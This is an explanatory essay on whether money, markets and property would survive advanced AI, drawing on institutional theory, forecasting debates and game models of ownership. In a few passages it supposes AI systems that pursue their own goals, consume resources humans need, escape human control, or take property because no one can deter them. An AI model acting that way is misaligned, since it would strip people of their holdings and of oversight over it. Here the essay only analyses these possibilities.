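# How advanced AI could transform money, markets and property

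## What an institution is, and what it means for one to survive

Money, markets, property and firms are institutions that organise most of economic life. An institution here means a set of rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them. A shopkeeper, for example, accepts a banknote for bread because she expects her suppliers to accept it from her. People made these rules when most goods were scarce, when each person knew only a little of what mattered, and when finding partners, bargaining with them and enforcing agreements took time and money. Highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could change some of those conditions. Some institutions might then end, others might serve a different purpose, and others might continue much as before.

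Three terms describe how far AI might advance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Full automation means that machines can do every job in the economy, including manual work, at least as well and as cheaply as people. AGI could arrive well before full automation, since AI might be able to draft contracts before there are affordable robots that can repair roofs. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures, but people still do most jobs. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AGI is a well-defined idea. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to Google DeepMind staff, Cowen (2026) described a continuum of ability with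 no single point at which AGI arrives. The definitions above support his view, since "nearly" sets no exact threshold. It is therefore safer to ask how a given ability would affect an institution than what would happen on the day AGI arrives.

### Rules, statuses and equilibria

The definition of an institution that social scientists cite most comes from the economic historian Douglass North. *Institutions* (North, 1991) defines institutions as constraints that humans devise to structure their political, economic and social dealings. These constraints can be formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993) also counts enforcement as part of the institution, and distinguishes the rules of the game from the players, which are organisations such as firms, trade unions and political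 parties. On this usage, a particular company is a player, while the company law that lets it own property and make contracts is an institution. Sociologists use the word more broadly, typically applying it to governments, families, universities and business corporations as well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*.

North also explained why people need such rules. Self-interested people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they are few in number, deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's past conduct. Cooperation is much harder among many strangers who meet only once. A village can therefore run largely on reputation, but a national market needs standard measures, contracts and courts, which are expensive. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. North and John Wallis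 estimated that the measurable part of these costs grew from 25 percent of United States national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970.

Following the economist Ronald Coase, North argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the arrangement with the highest total income whatever the rules were. Institutions matter because transacting is costly. A technology that made bargaining and checking almost free might therefore weaken one of the main reasons for having them, although earlier technologies did not shrink the transaction sector. Its share nearly doubled between 1870 and 1970, as the telephone and the first computers arrived, because people used cheaper communication to trade in more complicated ways with more strangers. North also believed that people with the bargaining power to write formal rules write them to serve their own interests rather than efficiency, so some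 rules still have defenders long after they have stopped being useful to anyone else.

The philosopher John Searle asked a different question: how can an object do something that its physical features don't enable it to do? A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but a twenty-dollar bill pays for lunch because people collectively accept it as money. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) called this kind of role a status function. The rules that create such roles typically have the form "X counts as Y in C" (Searle, 2007, *What Is an Institution?*). For example, a note from the official press (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The status brings rights and duties, which Searle considered most important because they give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to repay a loan has a reason to repay it even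 when she would rather keep the money.

Neither a rule on paper nor a list of statuses explains why people obey some rules and ignore others. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and ministers proposed repealing it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. On many American highways with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers treat the limit as nearer 75, since the police have little reason to stop anyone who exceeds 65 by a small margin. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, concluded from cases like these that an institution is a rule in equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. The standard example is driving, where each driver does best to keep to the same side as everyone else. Drivers know from the rule which side others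 will take, and they follow it to avoid a collision.

For property, suppose that two farmers each decide whether to use the same plot of land. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the farmer who chooses the row.

| | Uses the plot | Keeps off |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the plot** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Keeps off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both farmers use the plot, they fight and get 0. A farmer who uses it alone gets 2, and one who keeps off gets 1. The game has two equilibria in which one farmer uses the land and the other keeps off, but each favours one farmer arbitrarily. If both toss a coin to decide, each averages (0 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. If both instead follow the rule "use the plot if you were there first, otherwise keep off", they never fight and the land never lies idle. Each then averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, provided each arrives first half the time. Neither gains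 by breaking the rule while the other follows it, because a latecomer who uses the plot gets 0 instead of 1, and a first arrival who keeps off gets 1 instead of 2.

When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male already holds, the two skirmish and the intruder nearly always leaves. Hindriks and Guala do not call this an institution, because the butterflies cannot represent their rule in symbols and exchange it for another. Humans can do this, and a word like "property" makes it easy. In their view, Searle's formula is shorthand for two ordinary rules. A base rule gives the condition (being first on the plot, or being a note from the central bank), and a status rule gives what follows from meeting it (exclusive use of the land, or the power to pay).

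Searle rejected this reduction. He replied that the farmers' strategies are instructions and that no set of instructions amounts to a right, because an owner is not instructed to do anything. He denied that driving on the right is an institution, because it does not create rights and duties the way property does. He also saw no equilibrium behind property in a world of billions of people, many of whom are worse off because others own so much.

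Searle is right that people sometimes honour claims when it is not in their interest, and that the farmers' game leaves this out. But the game also leaves out police and courts, which change people's incentives. His own example shows how much they matter. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers who farmed 160 acres for five years came to own them. Federal law backed the grant, and by Searle's account people "cheated like crazy". Hodgson (2015) argued in *On defining institutions* that defining a class of things is a separate task from analysing it. That seems right, and it suggests using equilibrium to explain why an institution survives, however one defines the word. If AI changes what people gain by complying, or who can punish them, a rule can weaken while the statute stays unchanged. Searle's view also raises the question of whether an obligation can move an AI system or whether only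 incentives can.

### Three kinds of change

*Institutions and Functions* (Guala and Hindriks, 2020) treats an institution's function as the problem of coordination or cooperation that it helps people solve. Once we distinguish an institution's rules from its function, "the end of money" or "the end of property" could mean several things.

A rule disappears when people stop following it, whether or not anyone repeals it. The French trouser ban had disappeared in this sense well before 2010.

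A rule can remain in force after it stops serving its function. In severe inflation, banknotes are still legally money, but they lose value so quickly that traders cannot rely on them between one sale and the next purchase. The Roman historian Suetonius repeats a report that the emperor Caligula planned to make his horse consul. Rome could have kept the consul's title and ceremonies that way, but the horse could not have done the work. Similarly, if self-driving cars used radio to coordinate whenever they met, the "keep right" rule would no longer prevent collisions, though it might remain law and habit for decades.

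The function can also stay the same when the rule changes. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and the new rule kept cars apart as the old one had.

The shift from metal coin to entries in bank ledgers is a larger test of these distinctions. Where people paid in silver, the base rule was roughly that a stamped disc of a certain weight is money. The Bank of Amsterdam, founded by the city in 1609, took in merchants' coins, credited the merchants with balances, and let them pay one another by moving sums between accounts. The city also required merchants to settle bills of exchange of 600 guilders or more through the bank, so anyone in large trade had a strong reason to hold an account. Bank balances now make up most of the money in rich countries.

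For payment, the function of money stayed the same while the rules changed. Guala and Hindriks take this view of new currencies in general: they leave the institution of money intact even when they rely on different rules and different kinds of objects. Whose acceptance counts once machines also pay and get paid is a further question. People still accept coins for small purchases, so the ledger rule was added to the coin rule and did not replace it. But some of what coins did besides payment was lost in the move to ledgers. A silver coin kept some of its value as metal if the government that struck it fell, and its owner could spend it without a bank's consent and without leaving a record. An ordinary bank balance has none of these advantages.

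The move from silver coin to ledgers also changed what money depends on. Silver coin depended on a supply of silver and on people's skill in spotting clipped or false pieces. Ledger money depends on honest books, solvent banks and courts that can make a bank pay. An institution can therefore keep its main function through an upheaval but depend on different conditions afterward. Money's survival through the move to ledgers is only weak evidence that it would survive AI, which might affect conditions that the earlier change did not.

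### When a changed institution is still the same one

One of the two serious ways to decide whether an institution has survived a change or been replaced is to look at its function, as Guala and Hindriks do. They distinguish types of institution from tokens. Money is a type, and the euro is a token of it, with a beginning, a territory and eventually an end. Something is a token of money if it solves enough, though not necessarily all, of a cluster of related problems, such as storing value and making exchange possible without barter. The edges of the cluster are fuzzy, and in a borderline case they would ask whether counting the new arrangement as money helps to explain and predict how it works. Hauswald, in *Institution Types and Institution Tokens*, finds difficulties in the distinction and in particular questions Guala's comparison between classifying institutions and classifying organisms.

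In *Institutional Genidentity*, the philosopher Joshua Rust argues that an institution survives change, however great, if each stage grows out of the one before. Kurt Lewin coined the term "genidentity" for the relation between an early embryo and the hen it becomes, which look nothing alike but are stages of one life. Rust's main example is Western marriage. Propertied Roman families arranged marriages to gain influence and pass on wealth, a private contract could be enough, and the wife and her property came under her husband's control. Modern couples marry mainly for companionship, the state sets the conditions of entry, and spouses have fairly equal rights. The function, rules and powers of marriage have all changed, but Rust still counts it as one institution. Formal institutions can change in this way through rules for amending rules, and informal ones through new examples that people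 come to copy, such as well-known couples and stories. But if the Visigoths who sacked Rome had imposed something just like modern marriage overnight, it would have been a new institution, because it would not have grown out of the Roman one.

The British House of Lords is a similar case. Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, recount how governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and removed most hereditary members around 2000. Little of the aristocratic chamber of 1800 remains, although nobody replaced it with a new house.

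Rust does not claim that his is the only sense of "same", and for economic institutions both senses are worth keeping, since function matters to anyone who needs the service and continuity to anyone who holds a claim. When the Confederacy fell in 1865, people in the American South went on using money, in the form of United States dollars, but those who held Confederate notes lost the value of those notes. When Germany replaced the mark with the euro, banks exchanged the old notes at a fixed rate and savers kept their savings. Money survived by function in both cases. Someone who wonders whether her house or pension would outlast the arrival of superintelligence is asking about continuity, so knowing that some system of property will exist does not answer her question.

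Cowen expects that people will have to "rebuild all human institutions" as AI spreads. He compares the result to the ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one by one. He thinks the rebuilding will take more than a year or two, since the United States needed forty years to make the best use of electricity. Several of his examples, such as think tanks and film-making, concern organisations more than rules. He mentions an advertisement for one person who would use AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) to do the work of a whole think tank. In North's terms, that changes an organisation but not the rules it operates under.

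Guala and Hindriks hold that the ship of Theseus puzzle does not arise for institutions, because institutions consist of rules, not people. An institution can therefore remain the same even if all its members are replaced at once. This is true of ordinary succession, in which each new judge or banker wants roughly what the last one wanted and has roughly as much to fear from breaking the rules. It is less certain if AI systems replace them. A rule stays in equilibrium only while those who live under it do better by following it, and AI systems might have different aims or have nothing to fear from the usual penalties. Replacing people with AI systems could then make the rules break down even if no one had changed them.

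AI could affect an institution in two ways. It could remove what makes a rule useful, such as scarcity or the cost of dealing with strangers, and people might keep following the rule after it stopped benefiting them. It could also remove what makes people comply, such as the power to punish a cheat or withhold work, in which case people might stop following a rule they still needed. To assess how AI would affect property, markets, firms and money, we need to identify the conditions each depends on and whether AI would remove them.

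## Forecasting a social order without precedent

Saying which of these conditions AI would remove requires a forecast, and economists' forecasts about AI differ enormously. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). After ten years, the lowest estimate would make the economy about 1 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and the highest would make it more than ten times as large. Economists have measured growth for generations, but they have much less evidence for predicting whether people will still earn wages or own houses.

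### Why the usual methods strain

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic alone makes part of the future impossible to predict. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, sets out the argument from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could fully describe a discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict history, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. For example, a banker in 1957 could have projected how many cheques Americans would write in 1980, but not how they would one day pay strangers safely over open computer networks, because nobody had yet invented the encryption this requires.

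Popper's argument matters more if AI speeds up research, because each year then brings more knowledge that no one could have foreseen. But it has limits, since people can expect better batteries in ten years without knowing how to build them. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, which state that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he gave economic theories as an example. An economist who doesn't know how to build a superintelligence can still ask what would happen to wages if one did every office job for less.

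Conditional predictions meet a different difficulty. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that a relationship measured under one policy may break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. It seemed to offer governments a permanent boom in return for permanent inflation. In Lucas's account, a seller who sees her own price rise cannot tell whether customers want more of her product or all prices are going up. She guesses that it is partly the first and produces more. In simplified form:

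output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that k, the percentage rise in output for each point of unexpected inflation, is 0.5, and that people expect inflation of 2 percent. If inflation turns out to be 4 percent, output rises above its trend by 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 percent. If the government then keeps inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect it, and the gain falls to 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. A statistician who had studied only the earlier years would have wrongly predicted that 4 percent inflation would keep output above its trend.

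The errors can be large. Lucas estimated that an investment tax credit that firms expect to last about a year could have roughly four and a half times the effect of a permanent one. He was writing about changes of policy, but the same reasoning applies when someone new makes the decisions. Suppose most of a bank's customers are too busy or forgetful to move their savings out of accounts that pay almost no interest, and the bank predicts from its records that the money will stay there. If those customers let AI agents move their balances each night to whichever bank pays the most interest, the prediction will fail, and so will any model of banking that relies on it.

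Lucas's remedy was to model the aims behind people's decisions instead of their past habits. He saw some hope of predicting how people would respond to a new policy that they fully understood. But while economists know roughly what savers want, they do not know what future AI systems will want.

Forecasters can sometimes use very little theory and count how similar cases turned out. An insurer prices fire cover for a house from the records of thousands of other houses, known as its reference class. There is no agreed reference class for advanced AI. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI as the latest in a series of waves of innovation that includes mechanisation and electrification. Money, property and wage work survived the earlier waves, so on this comparison they should survive again. The economist Robin Hanson prefers to compare AI with the arrival of humans, farming and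 industry. At a seminar described by MIT IDE, he called these the most disruptive transitions in history. That comparison gives reason to expect new institutions, but three cases are too few to show which ones. *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (Milanovic, 2026) mentions a bleaker comparison by Matthew Lowenstein, who likens people to horses, whose numbers grew while people needed them and fell once machines did their work.

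Each comparison rests on a real similarity, but the choice of comparison largely determines the answer before the forecaster looks at any evidence about AI. Zeytoon-Nejad also classes AI as both capital and "synthetic labor". No one would have said that of a steam engine, which is a reason to doubt that the earlier waves are a good guide.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit published "Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens", an essay criticising how economists model advanced AI. He argued that an economic model reduces a hugely complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to keep is harder, and economists learned to choose by studying economies in which only humans worked, owned and consumed. Some of their assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to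 list them.

In standard economic models, only people consume, and firms make profits for the people who own them. If AI systems spent resources they held on their own goals, that would presumably be consumption too. Economists also tend to take what people want as given. Kulveit compared people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can often change what she wants by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Models of competition depend on the number of competitors, and it is unclear how to count AI systems that can copy themselves or merge. Most models also assume that property rights are enforced.

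Kulveit thought economists had two sound options. They could broaden the analysis to cover every question whose answer could reverse the conclusion (a "crucial consideration"), even questions about politics or military technology. Or they could build a narrow model and state clearly where it applies. He objected to presenting narrow models as broad ones. Summaries and posts then repeat the paper's conclusion without its qualifications.

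He illustrated the danger with some arithmetic. If an analysis depends on ten independent crucial considerations, and each has a 60 percent chance of going the way the analyst assumed, the chance that all ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the ten assumptions depend largely on one underlying question, such as whether people keep control of AI systems. Say there is an even chance that they do, in which case each assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now

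0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

or 17 percent, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure. Correlation can also work against the analyst. Kulveit noted that some analyses combine assumptions that make each other less likely, which would push the figure below 0.6 percent.

A conclusion can also be true even if some of the assumptions behind it are false. Suppose that a failed assumption overturns the conclusion only a quarter of the time. The conclusion then survives each consideration with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, and survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Even if every failure reversed a yes-or-no conclusion, two reversals would cancel out, so the conclusion would be right about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Kulveit's 0.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often economists will be right, but his warning still holds, and anyone whose conclusion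 needs ten favourable answers should give a reason for each.

One commenter asked for a clear example of a model whose conclusion fails. The commenter doubted that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, depend on whether AI systems are consumers or influence what people want. In reply, Kulveit cited two works from his footnotes, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's "Capital in the 22nd Century". He put the chance that their central assumptions would hold at no better than about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's and one in a hundred for Trammell's. These estimates explain why he distrusts the two works, but they do not show that the works' conclusions fail.

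How far a forecast can be trusted depends on the conclusion readers draw from it. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 and AI systems come to consume 950 of it. A forecast of tenfold growth would be correct, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that people will be richer. People who once consumed 100 would be left with 50.

### What economics can say about any agent with goals

Economists can fairly reply that their basic ideas do not depend on human nature. Lionel Robbins defined economics in 1932 as the study of human behaviour as a relation between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. Only the word "human" limits that definition to people. An AI system that wants to prove theorems and build telescopes has to divide its electricity between them. If it has to pay for electricity, it has a reason to use less when the price rises. Even a superintelligence faces scarcity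 as long as its goals require energy, materials or time.

These principles do not determine which rules such agents would follow. Two agents that want the same power station might trade, share or fight over it. An economist has to add assumptions about who is stronger and who can punish a thief to predict which they would do. Incentives will still matter in a world of advanced AI, but that does not mean markets or property will survive.

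The other defence of ordinary economics is that a conditional model can be useful even if its conditions never hold. An engineer can state what load a bridge would carry if built with a certain grade of steel, and someone else can then check the steel, but only if the engineer names the grade. Economists may have too little incentive to state their conditions as clearly. One economist who replied to Kulveit reported that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. If that experience is common, published models will cluster around the old assumptions whether or not those are likely to hold, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

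### Hanson's society of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to apply standard social science to an unprecedented society. It describes a world economy dominated by "ems", short for emulations. To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. They could then copy the em cheaply, like any other software.

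Hanson's method is to fix one very specific scenario and apply standard theories to it consistently, he told Scientific American in the interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He would rely on betting markets to judge how likely each scenario is. He described what would probably happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it because, he argued in a passage that Econlib reprints, people can hardly choose where to push the future without knowing where it is heading. He compared this work to history in another interview, Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. He argued that historians also use theory to fill the gaps between documents, and that a student of the future just has fewer details to start from.

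Hanson made specific forecasts. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects the whole em population to descend from at most about a thousand people, most of them exceptionally productive, in clans of billions or even trillions of copies. He also expects the economy to double at least once a month, compared with about every fifteen years today. Such figures are very sensitive to error. Doubling every month for two years would multiply output almost 17 million times, while doubling every two months would multiply it about 4,000 times.

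Hanson's task is easier because ems are copies of people, so he can draw on what social scientists know about human behavior, such as how people compete, form groups and respond to pay. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on data, not by scanning brains. His method could still be applied to these systems, but there is less reason to expect his conclusions to hold.

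In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan was willing to grant the premise but said the reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". He thinks everything depends on which people become ems, and he said in another Econlib post that no standard academic theory covers that. If employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, as Caplan expects, then at least 90 percent of Hanson's details are wrong. Asked how accurate Hanson would be compared with tenured social scientists given the same task, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile. Caplan picks out one assumption and explains how much of the analysis would fail with it, which is what the commenter wanted from Kulveit.

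A critic in Washington Monthly suggested that Hanson's project might differ little from good science fiction, but thought that people could still identify the principles that determine the range of possible futures. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, was more favourable and valued the book for showing what social science can contribute, even if its details are debatable. Both judgements seem right. Working out a scenario in detail can expose contradictions that are easy to miss in a vague one, but every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true.

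### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Nobody can check Hanson's forecasts yet, but a famous older forecast can soon be checked. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He extrapolated from trends, supposing that capital might grow by 2 percent a year and judging that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent. He thought that once people had met their basic needs, they might share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

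Keynes's growth forecast has been largely accurate. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, reports that British output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its level in 1931. For the United States, ArtsJournal (2023) gives a rise of about six times between 1922 and 2022. The forecast range of four to eight times over a century corresponds to a fairly narrow range of annual growth rates, between 1.4 and 2.1 percent. When Keynes concluded that humanity might solve its economic problem within a century, he assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and world population has roughly quadrupled since 1930. Living standards rose about as he expected even though both assumptions failed.

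Keynes was wrong about working hours. His fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year, more than two-thirds below the 2,500 hours that British men worked on average in 1931. By 2011 their average had fallen only about a quarter, to 1,840. The economist Richard Freeman, quoted by Econlib, thought Keynes had underestimated how far economic incentives can induce even well-off people to work long and hard.

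Another explanation, according to Crafts, is that men took much of their extra free time at the end of their lives. A twenty-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement at 1931 rates of death and employment, and 16.4 years at 2011 rates. A long retirement is expensive, which gives people a reason to keep working full hours until then. The time a man could expect over his lifetime for leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 percent, compared with the 53 percent Crafts estimates Keynes would have predicted. For leisure alone, the increase was 42 percent against an estimated 56.5 percent, partly because men did more housework as more married women took paid jobs. These comparisons make Keynes's error look smaller, though he was still wrong about the fifteen-hour week. They also depend on Crafts's guesses about what Keynes would have assumed, because Keynes never made a lifetime forecast.

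Keynes also predicted that people would come to see the love of money as something like an illness, and would discard customs about wealth and reward that they had kept only because these helped capital to grow. But he warned that this was at least another hundred years away, so the survival of moneylending and great fortunes in 2026 does not refute him. The parts of his essay that can be checked suggest that he was better at predicting how much richer people would become than what they would do with the wealth. A single forecast cannot establish a general rule, but it is a reason for caution about claims that abundance will make people give up an institution.

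### Point forecasts, scenarios and conditional models

Keynes's figure for living standards was close to what forecasters call a point forecast, which gives a number for a date, sometimes with a range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports recent forecasts of this kind from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, a little faster than the 2.0 percent in typical medium-run forecasts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that the economists expected the labour-force participation rate to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.2 percent in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and to 55.0 percent if it is rapid. The range for the rapid case was 45.5 to 61.0 percent.

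Outsiders can check point forecasts against outcomes, and a good record is a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of next year's economic growth. Such forecasts are less useful for predicting how institutions will change. A question about the labour force in 2050 assumes that people will still look for jobs and that statisticians will still count them. The respondents have all learned from the same past, so their agreement may reflect that shared experience more than independent evidence. The survey also closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI.

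A scenario describes a possible future in enough detail for people to plan for it, without claiming that it is likely. The economist Anton Korinek chose to use scenarios because of "profound uncertainty" about AI's path, as he explains in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. With Donghyun Suh, he compared gradual automation with two futures in which transformative AI arrives, one in five years and the other in twenty. A government can use these scenarios to look for policies that would work tolerably well in all three. It would also need probabilities to decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

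Many economists who disagree about AI's likely economic effects have accepted that they cannot yet estimate them reliably. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They offered no set of predictions, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *We are driving in the fog*. Korinek, one of the organisers, called it "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". The signatories included Acemoglu, a leading sceptic about AI and productivity, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who had found many of Acemoglu's projections puzzling.

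Two months later, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combined scenarios with a conditional model, which calculates results from stated assumptions. A user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity on each task and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. The model then calculates paths for output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Korinek and colleagues state that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no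 probabilities to them.

Two economists who disagree about AI could use such a model to find the assumption behind their disagreement. They would still need evidence about which assumption is right, and economists dispute even present-day measurements. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people most want to label as at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

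In a comment under his essay, Kulveit named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistakes the essay described. The September paper largely supports this. Korinek and colleagues state that they leave out politics, catastrophic risks, financial disruption and rapid advances in robotics, and that last omission is largely why they stop at 2030. Their caveats do not mention AI systems that own or consume things, but this matters less over so short a period.

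Even their extreme scenario has people looking for jobs and owners collecting returns on capital, because the model assumes both from the start. It can show how much workers might lose within those institutions, but not whether the institutions would survive. To study that, economists would have to let the rules vary as well as the quantities. They could ask, for example, what would happen to ownership if legal owners could no longer enforce their claims.

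## Whether human property claims would hold

A thief who steals a bicycle possesses it, because she physically controls it, but its owner still has a property right, which is an enforceable claim to use a thing, exclude others from it, earn from it or transfer it. AI could affect possession and property separately. People might go on living in their homes after their legal claims to them became worthless, or keep valid claims to things they no longer controlled.

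The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out the eleven standard parts of ownership that the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed in 1961. An owner can possess a thing, use it, decide who else may use it, take the income from it, and consume or destroy it. She can also transfer it, her claim has no end date, and she is secure against expropriation. She has a duty not to use the thing to harm others, and creditors can take it if she fails to pay her debts. When a lesser right such as a lease runs out, full control returns to her.

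These parts often belong to different people. A tenant has the use of a flat while the landlord gets the rent. A shareholder can collect dividends and sell her shares, but she has no right to use the company's offices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) discusses a narrow view on which shares and bank balances are not property, since nobody can touch or occupy them. Whether or not they count as property, they are more fragile than claims to physical things. If every court and registry stopped working, a homeowner would still be inside her house, at least until someone stronger took it, but a shareholder would have no asset in her possession.

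Owners rarely have to defend their claims alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, workers occupy a steel factory to stop its owner from closing it. She calls the police, who evict them at public expense. Her right is worth something because people with more force than she has will enforce it.

### Where ownership comes from

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that property began as a convention. Each person leaves other people's goods alone because she expects them to leave hers alone, and everyone can see that this suits them better than constant theft. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he compared this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised to. The convention grows slowly, as people experience the trouble that breaking it causes. He thought people needed it only because they are selfish and goods are scarce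 and easy to carry off, so they would not need it if everything were as plentiful as air.

Biologists later found a similar logic in animals. In 1976 John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed contests over territory with a model called the Hawk-Dove game. It resembles the farmers' game described earlier, but it makes the cost of fighting explicit. Two animals want a patch worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs C. A "hawk" always fights and a "dove" always gives way to a hawk. Two hawks each win half their fights, so each averages (V − C)/2, and two doves share the patch and get V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal that chooses the row are:

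| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | 1 |

When nearly all the animals are doves, hawks do well and multiply, but when nearly all are hawks, they injure one another and doves do better. The population settles where a fraction V/C of the animals, here half, play hawk. Both strategies then have the same average payoff, (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 for a hawk and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for a dove.

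Suppose the animals can tell who arrived first, and follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, give way if you are the intruder". An animal that is the owner half the time averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, twice as much as before, and nobody gets hurt. The rule is also stable. A newcomer that always fought would average only 0.5 (2 as an owner, −1 as an intruder), and so would one that always gave way (1 as an owner, 0 as an intruder). As Maynard Smith put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), animals can settle such a contest by convention, without fighting.

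The opposite rule, under which the owner always yields to the intruder, would also earn 1 and be stable in this simple game. Biologists have rarely seen it in nature, perhaps because two animals following it would keep swapping places. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) presents the Hawk-Dove game as one way to understand how possession relates to property in human societies too.

The owner's rule depends on the harm from losing a fight, C, being larger than the value of the patch, V. Suppose one party is so tough that a defeat sets it back only 1. If it wins half its fights against owners who resist, it averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by retreating, so it attacks. A party that is likely enough to win will also attack, even if a defeat would set it back the full 4. If it wins nine fights in ten, it averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. The owner would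 average 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.4 by resisting, so she gives way and the stronger party gets the patch without a fight.

Hume, in *Of Justice*, reached the same conclusion without the mathematics. He imagined a rational species living among humans but far too weak to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans would owe these creatures kindness but not justice, and that they could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans this way, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice" in dealing with them.

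A frail pensioner today can own a flat that any burglar could take from her by force. However weak she is, the burglar would risk arrest and prison, which can outweigh the value of the flat. Whether she could keep the flat from a superintelligence would depend on whether anyone was able and willing to impose consequences serious enough to deter the AI.

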